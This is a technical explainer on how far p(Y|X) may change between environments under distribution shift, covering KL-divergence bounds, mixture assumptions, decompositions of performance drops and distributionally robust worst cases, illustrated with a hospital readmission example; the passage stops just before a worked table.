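# Limiting how far p(Y|X) may change between environments: KL bounds and targets close to the source data

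## Why a guarantee in a new environment needs an assumption about p(Y|X)

A predictive model learns from records that contain both the inputs X and the outcome Y, then predicts Y for cases where only X is available. Classical learning theory assumes that the old records and the new cases come from the same distribution. They often come from different ones, as when a hospital adopts a model built at other hospitals or a bank scores this year's applicants with last year's model. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and researchers study when good performance in the old settings guarantees anything about performance in the new one.

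If p(Y|X) may change without limit between environments, no guarantee better than a trivial one exists, however much data the learner has. A useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption that limits the change. One kind of assumption caps the size of the change, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Another takes the new environment to be a blend of the old ones, or close to one.

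### Environments, risk and the two factors of a joint distribution

An environment, also called a domain, is a setting, such as a hospital or a year, with its own joint distribution of X and Y. The source environments supply labelled training data, meaning data that include the outcomes. The target is the environment where people will use the model. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures the error of predicting f(x) when the outcome is y, and the risk of a predictor f in an environment is its expected loss there. Empirical risk minimisation, the standard way to learn, picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training sample. The survey *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the case for this method assumes training and test data share one distribution; under severe shifts, models trained this way have often done worse than random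 guessing.

Every joint distribution splits into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). The factor p(X) is the mix of inputs: how many patients are over eighty, how many have diabetes. The factor p(Y|X) is the distribution of outcomes among cases with a given input. The risk at the target T uses both:

R_T(f) = Σ_x p_T(x) Σ_y p_T(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

Under covariate shift, p(X) changes between source and target while p(Y|X) stays the same. A change in p(Y|X) is called conditional shift, concept shift, concept drift or Y|X shift.

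The running example is a single type of patient, so X is the same for everyone. Source hospitals A, B and C have true readmission rates, free of sampling error, of 10%, 14% and 18%. At a new hospital, D, the rate is 25%, but the learner has seen none of D's outcomes. The loss is 1 if the patient is readmitted and 0 if not, so the risk equals the readmission rate whatever the predictor. The question is how high the rate at D could be, given what the learner knows about A, B and C. Readers can check each assumption against the true rate of 25%.

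### What unlabelled target data can show

Hospital D can usually share its patients' records before anyone knows who will return. Those records are a sample from the target's p(X), so a learner can compare them with the source records and estimate the change in p(X) as closely as the sample size allows. On their own, they carry no information about p(Y|X). If p(X) stays the same, any monitoring statistic computed from the inputs alone keeps the same distribution, even if p(Y|X) changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument for systems that score risk, and reports exactly zero movement in every proxy metric when only p(Y|X) changed. That result follows from the argument, so it mainly serves as a check on the algebra.

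p(X) and p(Y|X) often change together, and a drift detector that uses no labels may then raise an alarm. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) therefore counts this mixed drift as detectable, along with drift in p(X) alone. But the alarm responds to the change in p(X) and does not measure how much p(Y|X) has changed.

More unlabelled data do not remove the need for an assumption about p(Y|X). In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study prediction sets, which list several plausible labels instead of a single guess. They give the learner unlimited target inputs, then construct two targets that agree on everything the learner observes but need sets of different sizes. A rule that is reliable on both must return needlessly large sets on one of them.

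The same gap prevents us even from finding out how well an existing model is doing. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, for an arbitrary classifier, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if the source distribution and the target's p(X) together determine a unique target p(Y|X). Their example uses two Gaussian clusters, but a blood test shows the same problem. Suppose that half of the source patients return, and that the test is positive for 80% of those who return and 20% of those who do not. Half of the source patients then test positive, and 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives return. At the target, 65% test positive. If p(Y|X) has stayed the same, 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 20% = 59% of target patients return. Under the label shift assumption, p(Y) may change but p(X|Y) does not, so the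 test is still positive for 80% of those who return and 20% of those who do not. The share q of patients who return then solves 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.65, which gives q = 75%. Both assumptions fit all the available data, so a method that gives the right rate under one will give the wrong rate under the other.

Garg and colleagues nonetheless propose an estimator, which counts the target cases where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold tuned on source data. On their benchmarks it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. They acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts, so its results are best treated as evidence about the shifts in those benchmarks.

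A little algebra locates the missing information. Write r_S(x) and r_T(x) for a predictor's expected loss on cases with input x at the source and at the target. Then

R_T = R_S + Σ_x (p_T(x) − p_S(x)) r_S(x) + Σ_x p_T(x) (r_T(x) − r_S(x))

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) applies this identity to inputs that a neural network has recoded. Labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs are enough to compute everything except the last sum, which is the effect of a change in p(Y|X). In the hospital example there is only one x, so the middle sum is zero and the last sum equals the whole difference between B's 14% and D's 25%.

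One popular family of methods trains the network to recode the inputs until source and target look alike. This can make the last sum larger. Wu and colleagues give the example of a source that is half cats and half dogs and a target that is three-quarters cats. If the recoded distributions match exactly, a classifier that is perfect on the source calls half of the target pictures dogs, so it is right on at most 75% of the target.

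### Swapped labels, and what the 2010 theorems prove

Suppose that at the source hospitals every patient with a positive test returns and no patient with a negative test does. Two possible targets have the same mix of patients. In the first, the source rule still holds, and in the second it is reversed, so that exactly the patients with a negative test return. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it outputs the same predictor. That predictor is right about each patient in one target and wrong in the other, so its two error rates sum to 1 and the larger is at least 1/2. The learner therefore can't guarantee a lower error rate than tossing a coin for each patient, which requires no data.

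The swap rules out any guarantee that depends on the source data, but trivial guarantees still hold. For example, the readmission rate at D is at most 100%, and Han and colleagues note that a rule returning every label always includes the true one.

An obvious reply is that nobody expects labels to swap, and that an unchanged p(Y|X) is a sensible default. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined how far that default goes. In their set-up there is one source, one target and a yes/no outcome. The learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and its yardstick is the best predictor in some class H. They consider three conditions:

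- Covariate shift: p(Y|X) is the same at source and target.
- Similar inputs: a distance d between the two versions of p(X) is small. It compares the probabilities that source and target give to the regions where two members of H disagree, and takes twice the largest difference.
- A good joint predictor: some single member of H does well in both places. The measure is λ, the smallest achievable sum of source error and target error.

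Earlier work had shown that a predictor with low source error also has low target error if the inputs are similar in both environments and some predictor in H does well in both. The target error of every h in H is at most its source error plus d, which measures how much the input distributions differ, plus λ, the lowest combined source and target error of any predictor in H. The 2010 theorems show that neither condition can be dropped, even under covariate shift, where p(Y|X) is the same in both environments.

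To prove the case without a good joint predictor, let H contain the threshold rules on a line, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Of many evenly spaced points numbered along the line, the odd-numbered ones form the source, all with label 0, and the even-numbered ones form the target. Every interval holds almost the same share of each, so d is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because the environments have no points in common at which p(Y|X) could differ. Yet the target labels could all be 0 or all be 1, and the learner's data are the same in both cases, so its two target errors again sum to 1. Hence for every learner, and for samples of any size, some labelling makes the target error at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, even though some threshold rule has no target error. A similar interleaving of points proves the companion theorem, that covariate shift with a small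 λ is not enough when the inputs differ.

Ben-David and colleagues also test the usual remedy for covariate shift, which is to reweight the source sample until its inputs are distributed like the target's. Suppose the source inputs are uniform on 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and all target inputs lie above 0.9. Without weights, the best threshold on the source predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it. If the target labels are 1, as at the source, this rule is wrong on every target case and reweighting corrects all the errors. If the target labels are 0, the unweighted rule is right on every target case and reweighting makes it wrong on every one. The training data are the same in both situations, so a learner can't tell from them whether reweighting will help.

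These results concern the worst case over possible labellings for a learner with no target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation works in practice. The odd-and-even example satisfies covariate shift only because source and target share no inputs. When the inputs overlap enough, covariate shift can support a limited guarantee. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) assumes that one rule from the learner's class labels both environments and that the density ratio, the probability of an input under the target divided by its probability under the source, never exceeds some number w. Target error is then at most w times source error, so whatever is learnable without shift stays learnable with polynomially more data. The bound is useful when source error can approach zero, but it may be vacuous when outcomes are noisy. For example,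 a source error of 30% and w = 4 give an upper bound of 120%.

Even with overlap, a learner may need a very large number of samples. In *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David presents a result from joint work with Ruth Urner in which covariate shift holds, the density ratio is at most 2 and a very simple class contains a perfect predictor for the target. To have error at most ε with a failure probability of δ, a learner still needs at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))|X|) samples, source and target together, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. With fifty yes/no attributes and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 26 million samples. Pagnoni and colleagues object that the hard case behind this result is hard even without any shift. They are right about the case, and their result is compatible with this one because they require a class that fits both the source and the target, while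 the simple class in the lower bound fits only the target.

In a more recent line of work, which includes *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the learner inspects the unlabelled target inputs and either rejects them or returns a predictor with a guarantee. The guarantee still depends on λ, and *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that λ cannot in general be estimated without target labels. Hospital D would pass any such inspection, because its patients of the given type have the same X as those at the other hospitals.

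### KL divergence and mixtures

Another form of the bound on target error replaces λ with the average gap between the source and target labelling functions, which give the probability of the outcome given x. As *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates it, target error is at most source error, plus twice the total variation distance between the two input distributions (the largest difference in probability they give to any event), plus that average gap. The data give no information about the gap, so a guarantee requires an assumed upper limit on it. Stating that limit requires either a way to measure the gap or a description of the permitted targets.

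KL divergence is one such unit. For a distribution Q measured against a reference P,

D(Q||P) = Σ_y Q(y) log(Q(y)/P(y))

It is the average under Q of the log of the density ratio. It is zero only if Q equals P, and infinite if Q allows an outcome that P rules out. Take P to be a readmission rate of 14%, which is B's rate and also the plain average of A, B and C, and take Q to be D's 25%. With natural logarithms,

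D(Q||P) = 0.25 × log(0.25/0.14) + 0.75 × log(0.75/0.86) ≈ 0.145 − 0.103 = 0.042

The order matters. With 25% as the reference and 14% as the distribution under test, the divergence is about 0.037.

A mixture of sources is an average of the source distributions with non-negative weights that sum to one, and the set of all mixtures is their convex hull. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on A, B and C give a readmission rate of 0.5 × 10% + 0.25 × 14% + 0.25 × 18% = 13%. No weights can take the rate below 10% or above 18%, so D is not a mixture of the sources. If we mix whole joint distributions over many patient types, the weights within a type also depend on how common that type is at each hospital, but the rate for this type still lies between 10% and 18%.

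### The choices, from strict to loose

Each assumption defines an uncertainty set, the collection of target distributions that it permits. The worst-case risk of a predictor is its highest risk over that set, and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means choosing the predictor with the best worst case. Where a divergence defines the set, its largest permitted value is the radius, δ from here on. For the one patient type the choices look like this:

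| Assumption about the outcome given the inputs | Rates it permits at D | Does it include 25%? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: the same as at the sources | A single rate | No |
| Bounded change: KL divergence from 14% at most δ | An interval around 14% that widens with δ | Only if δ is at least about 0.042 |
| Mixture of the source conditionals | 10% to 18% | No |
| Near a mixture | 10% to 18%, plus a margin | Only if the margin reaches 7 percentage points |
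| Unrestricted | 0% to 100% | Yes |

p(Y|X) already differs among A, B and C, which is evidence against the assumption that it is fixed, even without D. With only one source, the learner would have had no sign that p(Y|X) changes. The guarantee in the last row of the table always holds but is useless. In the rows between the first and last, a wider set of allowed p(Y|X) is more likely to contain the true target, but it also raises the worst-case loss that the learner must plan for.

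The order of the rows is approximate because the KL bound's place depends on its radius. Hospital C's rate of 18% has a divergence of about 0.006 from 14%, and hospital A's rate of 10% has a divergence of about 0.007. A radius of 0.005 therefore excludes both hospitals, even though they supplied data. A radius of 0.01 includes every mixture, but also a rate of 19%, which no mixture can produce. The KL assumption fails if p(Y|X) changes by more than the radius allows, while the mixture assumption fails if the target is not a mixture of the sources, even if it is close to one.

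Ben-David and colleagues propose that an assumption should be precise enough for mathematics and strong enough to yield a guarantee, and that a domain expert should be able to judge whether it holds in the case at hand. Their impression in 2010 was that very few assumptions then in use met all three requirements. The mixture assumption, which they credit to 2009 work by Mansour and co-authors, does fairly well on the third. A clinician may have a view on whether D's patients resemble a mixture of those at A, B and C, but would probably find it harder to judge whether a divergence stays below 0.042.

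## Finding out whether p(Y|X) has changed, and by how much

To measure how much p(Y|X) differs between two environments, the learner needs outcomes from both. Hospital D has none yet, but the learner can compare A, B and C, and D can follow its first few hundred patients once the model is in use. Comparing the sources gives only a rough guide to the target, since the largest gap among them is 8 percentage points, between A and C, while D's rate is 11 points above B's and 15 above A's.

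### Splitting a performance drop

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider a team with enough labelled target data to evaluate a model but too little to train a new one. They split the rise in loss into parts due to changes in p(X) and in p(Y|X).

The identity that Wu and colleagues used already makes such a split, but it averages the change in loss over all the target's inputs. Some of those inputs may never occur at the source, and there the source loss r_S(x) has no value. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two versions of p(Y|X) over a shared input distribution m, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places:

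m(x) ∝ p_S(x) p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x))

Writing E_m for an average over this shared mix, the rise in loss is a sum of three steps:

R_T − R_S = (E_m[r_S] − R_S) + (E_m[r_T] − E_m[r_S]) + (R_T − E_m[r_T])

In the first bracket, the inputs change from the source mix to the shared mix while p(Y|X) stays the same as in the source. In the middle bracket, the inputs stay at the shared mix and p(Y|X) changes from source to target, so this bracket is the part due to the change in p(Y|X). In the last bracket, the inputs change from the shared mix to the target mix.

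Suppose that, in the running example, B and D also treat a second, sicker type of patient, and that D has now recorded outcomes. The loss is still 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise.

| | First type | Second type | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients at B | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of patients at D | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Share in the shared mix | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Readmission rate at B | 14% | 24% | 16% |
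| Readmission rate at D | 25% | 45% | 41% |

On the shared mix, B's rates average 19% and D's average 35%. The total rise of 25 points therefore splits into 3 points for the first bracket, 16 for the change in p(Y|X) and 6 for the last bracket.

The 16-point figure depends on which mix of patients is used for the average. The same changes in p(Y|X) average 13 points over B's patients and 19 over D's. The share of the rise due to p(Y|X) is therefore 52%, 64% or 76%, depending on the mix. More data would not settle which is right, because each figure measures the effect on a different mix of patients. The 19-point figure is the most relevant for someone who will use the model at D.

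In practice the learner has to estimate the shared mix from samples. Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. They then weight each source case by the probability that it came from the target, and each target case by the probability that it came from the source, with a correction for unequal sample sizes. A first-type patient at B gets a weight of 0.2 and a second-type patient 0.8, so the two types count equally in total. The three brackets are differences between weighted and unweighted average losses, and under some regularity conditions one can compute confidence intervals for them.

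Each bracket suggests a different remedy. Cai and colleagues tested this by predicting employment from census data, using shifts whose causes they knew because they had created them. When the training data contained nobody over 25, most of the drop fell in the last bracket, and training a new model on more people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented in the training data, the first bracket was larger, and reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. If the middle bracket is large, the remedy is to collect outcomes from the target or use different input variables.

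They also studied a network that recodes satellite images so that old and recent ones look alike. Compared with ordinary training, the recoding reduced the part of the drop due to changes in the inputs, but it increased the part due to changes in the outcome given the recoded inputs and did not improve target accuracy. Wu and colleagues' example of cats and dogs shows how this can happen.

### When the inputs barely overlap

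Suppose that only 1% of B's patients are of the second type and only 1% of D's are of the first. The shared mix is still half and half, so with 1,000 labelled patients at each hospital, ten people carry half the weight in each hospital's weighted average. One extra readmission among those ten moves the average by 5 percentage points. If the hospitals have no type of patient in common, m(x) is zero everywhere and the p(Y|X) part is undefined.

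A type of patient whom only D treats gets no weight in the shared mix. Any loss on such patients goes into the last bracket, which Cai and colleagues count as an effect of p(X). This is a convention, because B has no outcome records for those patients from which to tell whether p(Y|X) differs. If the middle bracket is small, an analyst should check how many cases it is based on before concluding that p(Y|X) is stable.

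Even with good overlap, the middle bracket measures loss and does not directly give a KL radius. The KL divergence between D's rate and B's is 0.042 for the first type and 0.105 for the second, so a radius that just covers the first is too small for the second. Changes can also cancel. If the second type's rate had fallen by 11 points while the first type's rose by 11, the middle bracket would be zero even though p(Y|X) had changed for every patient.

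### How often p(Y|X) is to blame

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this split to many real shifts. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets. Three come from the US census (income, public health coverage and residential mobility), one covers US road accidents and one covers taxi trips. They chose seven source-target pairs to represent a wide range of shifts, and trained 22 kinds of model in over 86,000 configurations. The figures below are for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

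| Data | Source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public coverage | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public coverage | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

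The last pair is artificial. Liu and colleagues built it by resampling ages because they found so few natural shifts in which p(X) dominated.

The wider count covers 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Changes in p(Y|X) accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of these pairs, and for over 60% of it in 70.2%. (The paper's introduction gives a rounder figure of 80% for the pairs in which p(Y|X) was the main cause.) The count leaves out shifts that did little damage, so it does not show how often p(Y|X) changes in general. In about 17% of the pairs, p(Y|X) accounted for between 50% and 60% of the fall, and a different choice of shared mix could bring that share below half, as the hospital example suggests. Cai and colleagues found, however, that their conclusions changed little under other definitions of the shared mix. Even if the share dropped below half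 in all the borderline pairs, p(Y|X) would remain the main cause in about 70% of the 169.

These results are for tabular data. Liu and colleagues expect p(Y|X) to change less for images and text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed to assign the label.

The diagnosis is still needed because robust methods did not do well enough to replace it. Liu and colleagues report that the performance of DRO methods varied a lot with their settings, and that methods for imbalanced groups or fairness did about as well as the XGBoost models they were built on. Tree-based models such as XGBoost were competitive but still lost a good deal of accuracy. The ranking of methods changed from one shift to the next, so the best method for one shift was not a safe choice for another. Using a small labelled sample from the target for validation did help.

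Choosing the model with the best source accuracy cannot replace that sample. Across configurations, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy for the artificial age shift, but only 19% for the shift from California to Puerto Rico and 4% for the accident data.

### Differences between sites that covariates do not explain

A set of welfare-to-work experiments recorded more about each person than the census tables do, but most of the differences between sites remained unexplained. *Is it who you are or where you are?* (Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed three American trials with 69,399 participants at 59 sites. Each site had randomly assigned people either to a job training programme or to a group barred from it, and had recorded 23 covariates, including past earnings, number of children and schooling. The outcome was employment two years later.

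Lu and colleagues reweighted the participants at each site to resemble the pooled population, then estimated how much the programme's effect still varied between sites. The standard deviation of the true site effects was 0.060 (6 percentage points of employment) before reweighting and 0.057 afterwards. By their measure, 1 − (0.057/0.060)², differences in the recorded covariates explain just under 10% of the variation.

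If p(Y|X) had been the same at every site, for both trained and untrained people, reweighting to one population would have removed all the true variation. The result is therefore evidence of conditional shift, but weaker evidence than the 10% suggests. Reweighting cut the effective sample size by about 70%, and the 95% interval for the second standard deviation runs from 0.036 to 0.083, so the covariates could explain much more of the variation or none of it. The study also measures treatment effects, which are differences between two groups. If a local recession lowered employment equally among trained and untrained people, a model predicting employment would fail there, but the treatment effect would stay the same.

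### A bound that does not need overlap

Cai and colleagues' method can't compare p(Y|X) on inputs that only one environment has. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, avoid this limit by comparing each source input with nearby target inputs. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, with a small penalty that makes the matching unique. For a predictor h their bound is

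R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + L_h L′ D_X + L D_{Y|X}

D_X measures how far the source inputs must be moved to match the target inputs. This matching pairs source inputs with target inputs, and D_{Y|X} is the average distance, over those pairs, between the source's outcome distribution at the source input and the target's outcome distribution at the target input. The L's are Lipschitz constants. L_h limits how fast the prediction can change with the input, L′ how fast the loss can change with the prediction, and L how fast the loss can change with the outcome.

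With the single patient type, D_X is zero, L is 1 and the two outcome distributions are 0.11 apart. The bound for D is 14% + 11% = 25%, which is exactly right.

A bound estimated from patient records would be much looser. The records show whether a patient returned, not the patient's probability of returning, so Chen and Xia's estimator averages the difference between the outcomes of matched patients. When all patients have the same X, it matches everyone at B equally with everyone at D. The chance that two such patients have different outcomes is 0.14 × 0.75 + 0.86 × 0.25 = 0.32, and the bound rises to 46%. Two hospitals that both had a rate of 14% would appear to be 0.24 apart. Chen and Xia prove that this upward bias is limited by the error that no model could remove. They expect that error to be small in practice, but it isn't small for outcomes as hard to predict as readmission.

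D_{Y|X} can also be positive when p(Y|X) is fixed, because it compares different inputs. If B treated only the first type of patient, D treated only the second, and both hospitals had B's rates for each type, D_{Y|X} would be 0.10.

The estimate needs labelled samples from both source and target, as well as the model's source error and its Lipschitz constant. With labelled target samples, one can already estimate the model's target error directly by averaging its loss on them. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how much each kind of shift contributes to the error than for predicting error before deployment, which is how Chen and Xia present it. In their test, a model trained to predict the heat stability of mutated enzymes in one family was applied to 179 other families. The errors were generally just below the bounds, so the bounds indicated which families the model would predict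 poorly, though computing them required labelled examples from each family.

### Unrecorded variables

Often p(Y|X) changes because X leaves something out. Let U be a variable that affects the outcome but is missing from the records. In environment e,

p_e(y|x) = Σ_u p(y|x, u) p_e(u|x)

Here p(y|x, u) is the same in every environment. If the distribution of U given X differs between environments, p(Y|X) differs too, so a shift in inputs looks like a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

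The whole running example could arise this way. Suppose that, at every hospital, 45% of first-type patients who live alone are readmitted, compared with 5% of first-type patients who don't. If 12.5% of first-type patients live alone at A, 22.5% at B, 32.5% at C and 50% at D, their readmission rates are 10%, 14%, 18% and 25%. Once the hospitals record who lives alone, this is an ordinary covariate shift. The learner can take the two rates from the sources and the 50% from D's unlabelled records, then calculate D's 25% without using outcomes from D or choosing a radius.

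Cai and colleagues built a case of this kind by leaving education out of the data for a model that predicts employment. The model was trained in West Virginia, and its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The split attributed much of the drop to p(Y|X), and a new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. The test shows that the diagnosis can point to a missing variable. It doesn't show how easily an analyst could guess which variable is missing, since Cai and colleagues had removed it themselves.

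The income model that Liu and colleagues took from California to Puerto Rico is a more natural case. When they added a census variable for how well a person speaks English, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico and barely changed in California, from 81.7% to 81.8%. The drop in accuracy between the two places shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. A team that chose variables by how much they helped on the source data would probably have left this one out.

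When the missing variable explains most of the change, recording it works better than any robust method. A method without data on who lives alone must give every first-type patient the same estimate. Even if that estimate matched D's rate of 25% exactly, it would be 20 points too low for half of those patients and 20 points too high for the other half. But recording the variable works only if it is available at both source and target, its values at the target also occur at the source, and p(Y|X, U) is stable. A hospital's discharge policy fails the second condition if D's policy is unlike any at A, B or C. It would also be hard to learn from three hospitals how much the policy matters, however many patients each one has. Lu and colleagues suspect that such site-level features account for much of the variation in the welfare-to-work trials.

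If nobody can collect the variable, an analyst can still assume a limit on how much its distribution differs between locations. *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations* (2021) does this for one of the same welfare programmes, using results from Los Angeles to bound the programme's effect in Riverside, and vice versa. It computes the bounds for a range of assumed limits, then compares them with the effect that a trial in the target location measured.

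## Bounding the KL divergence of p(Y|X) and computing the worst case

If nobody can record the missing variable, the learner can limit the change in p(Y|X) itself, without saying what causes it. Write P for the source distribution and Q for the target distribution. The assumption is

D(Q(Y|x)||P(Y|x)) ≤ δ for every x

For each value of X, the outcome distribution may differ from its source version by a KL divergence of at most δ. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) make this assumption in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* to choose policies, rules that assign an action, such as a treatment, to each person. They keep p(X) fixed and consider the worst case only for p(Y|X).

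### Extra log loss equals KL divergence

KL divergence may look like an arbitrary unit, but it has a direct meaning for predictors that output probabilities. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. If a hospital uses the source probabilities P(Y|x) for target patients of type x, its expected log loss is

Σ_y Q(y|x) log(1/P(y|x)) = Σ_y Q(y|x) log(1/Q(y|x)) + D(Q(Y|x)||P(Y|x))

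The sum on the right is the lowest expected loss any predictor can reach for these patients, and predicting with Q reaches it. The KL divergence is the extra loss from using the old probabilities. The extra loss over all target patients is the average of these divergences, so under the assumption it is at most δ for any mix of target patients.

In the running example, predicting B's 14% for the patients at D gives an expected log loss of 0.605. Predicting 25% would give 0.562. The difference, 0.042 before rounding the losses, is the KL divergence between the two rates.

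Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, measure error in this way and prove that a change in p(Y|X) sets a lower bound on the combined error of any single model. With equal numbers of patients from B and D, the two extra losses add up to at least about 0.019. A prediction of 19.5%, halfway between the two rates, achieves this minimum. A model that fits B perfectly has no extra loss at B and an extra loss of 0.042 at D.

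### The worst case and the distribution that attains it

For other losses, the learner has to find the highest expected loss among all distributions within the radius. There are infinitely many of these distributions, but the problem reduces to a search over one number.

Take a single x and a fixed predictor, and write ℓ(y) for the loss when the outcome is y. For a number t > 0, define the exponentially tilted distribution

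P_t(y) = P(y) e^{tℓ(y)} / M(t), where M(t) = Σ_y P(y) e^{tℓ(y)}

Tilting raises the probability of outcomes with a high loss and lowers the others, and M(t) makes the probabilities sum to one. For any Q with a finite divergence from P, the logarithm of Q/P_t equals the logarithm of Q/P, minus tℓ, plus log M(t). Averaging under Q gives

D(Q||P_t) = D(Q||P) − t E_Q[ℓ] + log M(t)

The left side is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. Rearranging, and using D(Q||P) ≤ δ,

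E_Q[ℓ] ≤ (δ + log M(t)) / t

This holds for every t, so the smallest value of the right side over t is also an upper bound. It is the exact worst case if some distribution reaches it, which P_t does when D(P_t||P) = δ. With finitely many outcomes, the divergence of P_t from P grows steadily from zero toward log(1/p) as t increases, where p is the source probability of the highest loss. If δ is below that limit, some t gives a divergence of δ, and the tilted distribution at that t is the worst case. If δ is at or above the limit, the worst case puts all its probability on the outcomes with the highest loss.

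*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), a paper on adapting models while they are in use, contains this short proof. Hu and Hong derived the general result earlier, for both discrete and continuous outcomes, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2013). They also showed that the minimisation over t remains valid when the learner is choosing a decision at the same time. The problem of minimising a maximum then becomes a single minimisation, called its dual. If the loss is convex in the decision, the dual is also convex after replacing t with 1/t, and standard software can solve it. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) instead rewrites the problem with exponential cones, a kind of constraint that some solvers accept directly.

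### Readmission rates and normal outcomes

For readmission, the loss is 1 or 0, so tilting multiplies the odds of readmission by e^t. Hospital A's rate is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radius of 0.05 corresponds to t ≈ 0.85, which multiplies the odds by about 2.35, so the worst-case rate is 2.35/(2.35 + 9), or about 20.7%. The worst-case rate is about 14.5% with a radius of 0.01 and about 25.7% with a radius of 0.1. Starting from B's 14%, a radius of 0.05 gives a worst-case rate of 26.0%, just enough to include D.

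The same calculation can start from a worst-case limit and find the source rate needed to meet it. Suppose a hospital must keep a complication rate below 10% in every environment within the radius. Hu and Hong compute that the source rate must then be below 6.3% for a radius of 0.01, 3.1% for 0.05 and 1.7% for 0.1. If the limit is 5% and the radius is 0.05, the source rate must be below 0.8%.

For an outcome with a normal distribution, the dual has a closed form. Let the loss be the outcome itself, say length of stay, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then log M(t) = tμ + t²σ²/2, and the bound to minimise is

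μ + tσ²/2 + δ/t

The best t is √(2δ)/σ, which gives a worst case of μ + σ√(2δ). Tilting raises the mean by σ√(2δ) and leaves the variance unchanged. If stays average 6 days with a standard deviation of 2, the mean can rise by up to 0.63 days at a radius of 0.05 and by up to 0.89 days at a radius of 0.1.

The permitted move therefore grows with the square root of the radius. This is exact for the normal mean and approximate for other losses when δ is small, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss under the source. For a 10% readmission rate, σ is 0.3, so at δ = 0.05 the approximation gives a worst-case rate of 19.5%, compared with the exact answer of 20.7%. Small radii permit larger moves than they seem to, because cutting δ to a quarter only halves the permitted move.

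The worst case depends on the loss, even when P and δ are fixed. If a predictor outputs the source mean and the loss is squared error, the tilted distribution has the same mean as the source but a larger variance. At δ = 0.05, the variance and the expected squared error both rise by about 52%.

The calculation works only if M(t) is finite for at least one t > 0, which requires the probability of very high losses to fall at least exponentially. Hu and Hong prove that without this condition the worst-case loss is infinite for every positive radius. A log-normal distribution, a common model for medical costs, violates the condition. A learner may not notice the problem, because any finite sample has a largest cost and so gives a finite answer.

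### A limit at each x, on the average or on the joint distribution

So far the calculation has concerned one x. With many types of patient, one has to decide what the radius limits. The chain rule for KL divergence shows the options:

D(Q(X,Y)||P(X,Y)) = D(Q(X)||P(X)) + Σ_x Q(x) D(Q(Y|x)||P(Y|x))

The KL divergence between the joint distributions is the divergence between the input distributions plus the divergence between the conditional distributions p(Y|X), averaged over the target's inputs. Federici and colleagues use a version of this rule to separate covariate shift from conditional shift. An analyst can limit the divergence of p(Y|X) at each x, its average over x, or the joint divergence.

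Each choice has its own dual. Write M_x(t) for M(t) computed within type x, and p(x) for the mix of patients. The worst-case risks are

- with a limit at each x: Σ_x p(x) min_t (δ + log M_x(t))/t
- with a limit on the average: min_t (δ + Σ_x p(x) log M_x(t))/t
- with a limit on the joint distribution: min_t (δ + log Σ_x p(x) M_x(t))/t

A limit at each x uses a separate t for each type, while the other two limits each use one t for all types. For the same δ and p(x), the worst case never decreases from one line to the next. In the joint version, p(x) is the source's mix of types, because the target's mix may change within the budget.

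Suppose that 90% of a hospital's patients are low-risk, with a readmission rate of 2%, and 10% are high-risk, with a rate of 50%. The loss is still 1 for a readmission. With a radius of 0.05 and no known change in the mix, the worst cases look like this:

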